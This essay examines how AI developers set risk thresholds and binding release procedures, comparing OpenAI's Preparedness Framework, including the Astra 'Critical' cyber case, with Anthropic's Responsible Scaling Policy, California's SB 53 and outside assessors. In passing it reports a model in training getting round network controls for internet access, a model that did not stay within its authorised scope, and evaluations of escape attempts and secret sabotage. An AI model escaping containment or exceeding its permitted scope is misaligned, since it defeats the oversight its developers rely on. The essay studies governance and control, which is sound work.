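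The best argument for precaution is that averages are a poor guide when a single loss can be impossible to recover from. Suppose a bank with £50 million in capital can make an investment each year that has a 99% chance of earning £1 million and a 1% chance of losing £80 million. On average it gains £190,000 a year. But if the bank invests every year for 20 years, it has an 18% chance of failing (1 − 0.99²⁰), after which it cannot earn the money back.

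A defender of expected loss would reply that the £80 million should include the depositors' losses and the profits that the bank would never earn, and that the investment would then probably look bad on average too. This is a good reply for a bank, because people can roughly estimate the cost of its failure. It is weaker for a disaster that kills millions of people, because the answer then depends almost entirely on a price that nobody can justify. The people who would die have also not agreed to the risk, and most of them would get little of the benefit.

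The two approaches agree more often than this suggests. If the developer will learn something important by waiting three months, the rule for further tests may also favour waiting, especially before an irreversible step. The approaches conflict mainly when no further evidence is coming and the choice is between releasing the model and withholding it permanently.

British safety regulators set a limit for the worst risks and weigh costs against benefits below it. In guidance from 2001, the Health and Safety Executive suggests that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public is unacceptable in almost all circumstances, while a risk below about 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, operators must keep reducing the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. For a single accident that kills 50 or more people, the suggested limit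 is a chance of 1 in 5,000 a year. Tse and colleagues use similar categories for AI models, recommending full release in a green zone, restricted or staged release in a yellow zone, and no release in a red zone.

A limit lets organisations put precaution first for the worst outcomes without doing so for every decision. But it works only if they can estimate the risk well enough to tell whether it exceeds the limit. Engineers have decades of records on pressure vessels, while the biology panel's estimate for a deadly epidemic rose from 0.3% to 1.5% on one assumption about AI. If the limit were 1%, that assumption would determine whether the risk exceeded it. A developer in this position could compare the higher figure with the limit and, until it has better evidence, offer the model only to vetted customers through a service it can switch off.

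## Who decides and what the assessment changes

A limit on risk has no effect unless somebody has to act when an estimate exceeds it. Suppose the regional bank's staff email the chief executive their April threat model, which estimates the yearly chance of theft at 7.4%. She finds this worrying and adds it to the agenda for the June board meeting. However accurate the estimate is, it changes nothing the bank does in April and May. The bank therefore has to decide in advance which results require which action.

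### The parts of a binding procedure

The bank could write this rule at the front of its risk register. If the yearly chance of theft exceeds 5%, the chief operating officer has five working days to bring it below 5% or ask the board in writing to accept the higher risk until a stated date. If he does neither, the head of IT disconnects the website from the payment system.

This rule combines a threshold with a stated action. Without the action, staff would have to argue about how to respond to a high number just when acting on it is most inconvenient. The rule also names who must act. On the bank's Monday call, each of the five people could have hung up believing one of the others would deal with the problem.

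A deadline is useful only if missing it has a consequence. If OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary while a model is being trained, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Because whoever wants to continue must provide the proof, unclear evidence leads to a pause, whereas it would have no effect if the default were to continue.

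People who dispute a decision need a way to raise it with someone other than the person who made it. If the chief operating officer put the chance of theft at 4.5% and the fraud team put it at 5.5%, whether the rule applied would depend on whose estimate was used, so the team should be able to take the matter to the board without his permission. At OpenAI, any employee can report a suspected violation of the Preparedness Framework, and can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

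Outside review helps most when the decision-maker would benefit from one particular answer. The chief operating officer gets the complaints when a system is down, so the bank could have an outside tester check his claim that the risk has fallen below 5%.

The last part lists the conditions for reopening the case. For example, if the board accepts a risk because the vendor repairs serious flaws within a week, that acceptance should lapse the first time a repair takes three weeks. OpenAI promises in its framework for Californian and European law to record why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might fail.

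### How OpenAI and Anthropic decide

Developers typically use two thresholds in sequence, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The first is a level of ability that could enable extreme harm if the developer added no safeguards. The second is the level of risk, with safeguards in place, at which the developer will release the model or continue training it. Developers can test for the first threshold, but the second leaves much more to judgement because it usually depends on phrases such as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize".

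Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before release. If a model reaches "Critical" for cybersecurity, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company's leadership handles the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The OpenAI Foundation has announced that Paul Christiano, who evaluated advanced models for the US government, will join this committee.

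In November 2026, OpenAI described its safety reviews between stages and wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. This leaves unclear which determinations the group and the committee must see. It is also unclear who prepares the group's evidence. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

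Anthropic used to have a similar gate. Under an earlier version of its policy, it could deploy a model if the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds or if the company had put the required safeguards in place. If Anthropic could not implement the safeguards immediately, it only had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, replaced this gate with periodic risk reports and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of planned improvements. Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were not ready. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company now commits to holding back only if it is ahead of its competitors. Version 3.4, in force since July, has the same main parts.

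| Part of the procedure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and action | A strong argument that the risk is acceptable. No test result stops a release automatically. | Safeguards before release at "High". A halt in development at "Critical" until a standard exists. |
| Who decides | Executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can block large advances | The leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation |
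| When | A risk report every three to six months, with an update for a new model | Before each move to wider use |
| Outside review | Required in some circumstances | When OpenAI thinks a model warrants it and a suitable reviewer is available |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is outside Anthropic's management, chooses some of the company's directors. Since April, Anthropic has also let the trust request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. This gives outsiders more influence than they had in February, but a review that arrives between releases does not necessarily delay the next one.

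Mowshowitz mainly objects that Anthropic both promises a good argument and judges whether it is good. People who badly want to release a model can usually convince themselves that it is safe. The executives, board and trust can still say no, but no particular finding requires them to. The change also made some people trust Anthropic less. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees describing the old policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to.

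### From "cannot rule out" to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability under the company's rules. It had come to this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

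The events around this decision show how written rules and judgement combined.

| When | What OpenAI did | Rule or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in at Hugging Face | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks | Judgement. No capability threshold required it. |
| 7 August | Paused the Astra work that fell short of the new controls | Both. The framework requires safeguards during development for a model that may reach "Critical", but OpenAI chose which work to stop. |
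| 28 August | Restarted its largest planned training run | Judgement that its new security requirements were enough |
| 1 September | Designated Astra "Critical" and found its safeguards sufficient | Both. The framework calls for these findings but leaves room in how to reach them. |
| September | Released Astra, with advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers first | Both. The framework allows release with sufficient safeguards, and OpenAI chose the limits. |
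| From 20 September | Stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after one got round its network controls | Judgement |
| Late September | Shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Mostly judgement |

It is unclear whether OpenAI followed the instruction to halt development. The instruction applies to a model that has reached "Critical", and in August OpenAI had only failed to rule out that Astra had done so. In its framework for Californian and European law, OpenAI reports having treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. If it had treated Astra the same way, all development of the model would have stopped on 7 August until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard. Instead, some training and testing continued under the new controls. OpenAI could argue that these controls were the Critical standard.

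OpenAI then made the formal designation and declared the safeguards sufficient in the same announcement, so the halt never had to begin. A developer could exploit this by delaying the designation until its safeguards were ready. OpenAI may not have done so deliberately, since it spent those weeks gathering evidence and kept a significant amount of Astra work paused. But in 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached "Critical", and it appears to have judged Astra by the version it had not yet updated, so it was working out what "Critical" required while handling its first case.

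OpenAI also had to use judgement in designating Astra "Critical". A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI reported that Astra had broken out of a well-protected browser and taken full control of a well-protected operating system. Astra also scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recent flaws, and Astra exploited two previously unknown flaws while taking it. The browser and the operating system are only two systems, not "many", so OpenAI seems to have interpreted its threshold cautiously.

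The evidence on safeguards is harder for outsiders to use. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the previous model. Under the framework, staff are supposed to set a pass mark for each safeguard, but the announcement gives only the score. If each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried eight would succeed at least once about half the time. OpenAI's decision therefore depended heavily on the other safeguards, such as monitoring and limits on who could use its most advanced abilities.

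OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to press reports in September, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's framework sets no numerical limit for this behaviour, and leaders determined to release the model could probably have argued that monitoring made up for the problem.

### Absolute risk or added risk

Developers disagree about whether a threshold should limit the total risk or only the risk their own model adds. Suppose three developers have equally capable hacking models. Criminals now steal $8 million a year from small banks. They would steal $48 million if any one of the models were available, $50 million with two and $52 million with all three, because the second and third would let them do little that they couldn't do with the first.

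A limit of $30 million in total losses bars all three developers from releasing their models. A limit of $30 million in added losses also bars the first developer, whose model adds $40 million. But if that developer releases its model anyway, the other two may release theirs, because each adds only $2 million. One reckless company can therefore change what the rule allows for everyone. The small increases allowed by a moving baseline can also add up, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep".

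The second developer can reply that withholding its model would save the banks only $2 million a year and send its customers to the most reckless company. This is true once the first model is out. The absolute limit gives the best result if all three companies keep to it, while the calculation of added risk correctly describes what one company can change on its own. So the choice depends largely on whether a developer can rely on its competitors. Google warned in a 2025 policy, quoted by the Forum, that some of its safeguards would have much less social value if other companies did not adopt them.

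OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another company has released a "High" or "Critical" model without comparable ones. It must then announce the change, keep its safeguards stricter than the other company's, and find that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions would slow a race to weaken safeguards, though OpenAI itself judges whether it has confirmed the other company's release and whether the overall risk increases. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy gives more weight to what competitors do, on the grounds that a pause by careful developers could make the world less safe if careless ones carried on. This is a serious argument, but several companies can use it at once, each citing the others.

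### Who may set the limit

Companies developing advanced AI mostly set their own risk limits, whereas Britain's safety regulator publishes suggested limits for industrial accidents. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, accepts that deciding how much risk to tolerate requires public discussion and suitable institutions.

California's SB 53 does not set an acceptable level of risk, but it makes companies' choices easier to check. The state can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow their own published frameworks. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers.

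A fine of $1 million is small for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the law relies more on publicity and employees than on punishment. Penalising companies for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to write vague ones. Mowshowitz wonders whether this is why Anthropic calls the aims in its roadmap "public goals" rather than commitments. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which is the one the Californian law requires it to follow, repeats the definition of "Critical" almost word for word as its highest cyber tier but omits the instruction to halt development. Breaching that instruction would therefore probably not count as breaching the framework.

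*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing the law, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government bodies the means to verify them. It lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. It also recommends that the state strengthen independent evaluation, ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Two of the people who worked on the guide have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

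Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a US-led standards body that would test models itself. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before release, as under the June executive order. The review could later become mandatory. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and attempts by models to get round their safeguards, and would be updated every quarter. According to Business Standard, the scheme would apply to models from any country, whether or not their developers publish the weights, but would exempt less advanced models from start-ups and universities.

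Such a body would reduce developers' control over the evidence. But as long as the review was voluntary, the developer would still decide what to do about a bad result. Thirty days may also be too short, since OpenAI took 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a designation, even with full access to Astra. A review before release also does not cover harm during testing, such as the Hugging Face attack.

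InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, propose shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before a model crossed a limit. Altman and Brockman think society should decide how far AI may go, but they do not specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do.

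They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore have very different hacking abilities.

### Plans that only reassure

A company can have a complete binding procedure on paper and still be unprepared. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke called some disaster plans "fantasy documents". He argued that organisations write them for disasters nobody knows how to control, and that they serve mainly to convince others that somebody is in control. One of his cases is the oil industry's plan for a large spill off Alaska. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground there in 1989, the barge meant to carry the clean-up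 equipment was out of service and arrived many hours late.

Auditing such plans can add to the false comfort. Michael Power, an accounting professor, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors tend to examine an organisation's systems of control because these are easier to audit than its work. An auditor could confirm that a developer's advisory group met, received a report and recorded its decision, without learning whether any safeguard works.

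OpenAI's experience gives this criticism some support. On 18 August it described new network controls designed to prevent any single compromised program or service from giving unauthorised internet access. On 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The new controls may still have been much better than those in July, but OpenAI's description had made them sound stronger than they were.

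OpenAI has been more modest about its safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. In September it called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Defenders of written procedures can reply that exercises and outside checks expose those that would not work in practice. One unannounced drill would have shown that the barge was out of service. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape from its test environments. This tests the containment itself, though it may miss some weaknesses.

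Fewer organisations test whether a bad result would change a decision. The regional bank could phone the chief operating officer's deputy on a Saturday, report an invented flaw, and time how long it takes before someone is ready to disconnect the system. A developer could give its advisory group a realistic but invented test result two days before a launch. In the first version of its framework, in 2023, OpenAI promised safety drills, outside audits and a fast-track process for emergencies. Those measures could have included exercises like these.

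An organisation can count how often its assessments have changed anything. If one case in ten called for a restriction, the chance that 40 assessments in a row would rightly lead to none is about 1.5% (0.9⁴⁰). An organisation with such a record should suspect that its assessments only confirm decisions it has already made.

Outside assessors with enough access can check more than paperwork. In November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months and examine, among other things, whether OpenAI would detect a model that was secretly working against it. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed from Apollo's two reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or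 Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

These terms make it difficult to hide a bad result completely. However, Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the assessors have less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September. They also cannot stop a release.

### The case for judgement

OpenAI's actions after the July and September incidents are the best argument for leaving decisions to judgement. No threshold in its framework required the two-week pause or the 11-day stop, because OpenAI wrote the framework without anticipating agents that would attack outsiders during a test. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its new advanced models by six weeks, although it had dropped its pledge to pause. It said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident, according to a TechCrunch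 report cited by InfoCom.

Strict rules can also discourage honesty. If a finding of "Critical" automatically stopped all work on a model that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, the staff running the tests would be under great pressure not to reach that finding. OpenAI could choose a milder response, which may have made it easier to announce its "cannot rule out" conclusion the day after reaching it.

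However, these examples are a biased sample, because companies announce their pauses but seldom disclose proposed pauses that their leaders rejected. The people who decide whether to pause also gain from a release, and they will be under the most pressure when a competitor is about to overtake them.

An organisation can keep much of the benefit of judgement by making it easier to be stricter than the rule than to be more lenient. Anyone responsible for a system could pause it even if no threshold had been crossed, for a few days at first so that a mistaken pause does little harm. To go ahead after a threshold had been crossed, a named person would have to give a written reason and an expiry date, and tell an outside reviewer before acting. At the bank, the head of IT could disconnect the website from the payment system whenever she was worried, but only the board could leave them connected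 once the chance of theft had been above 5% for five working days.
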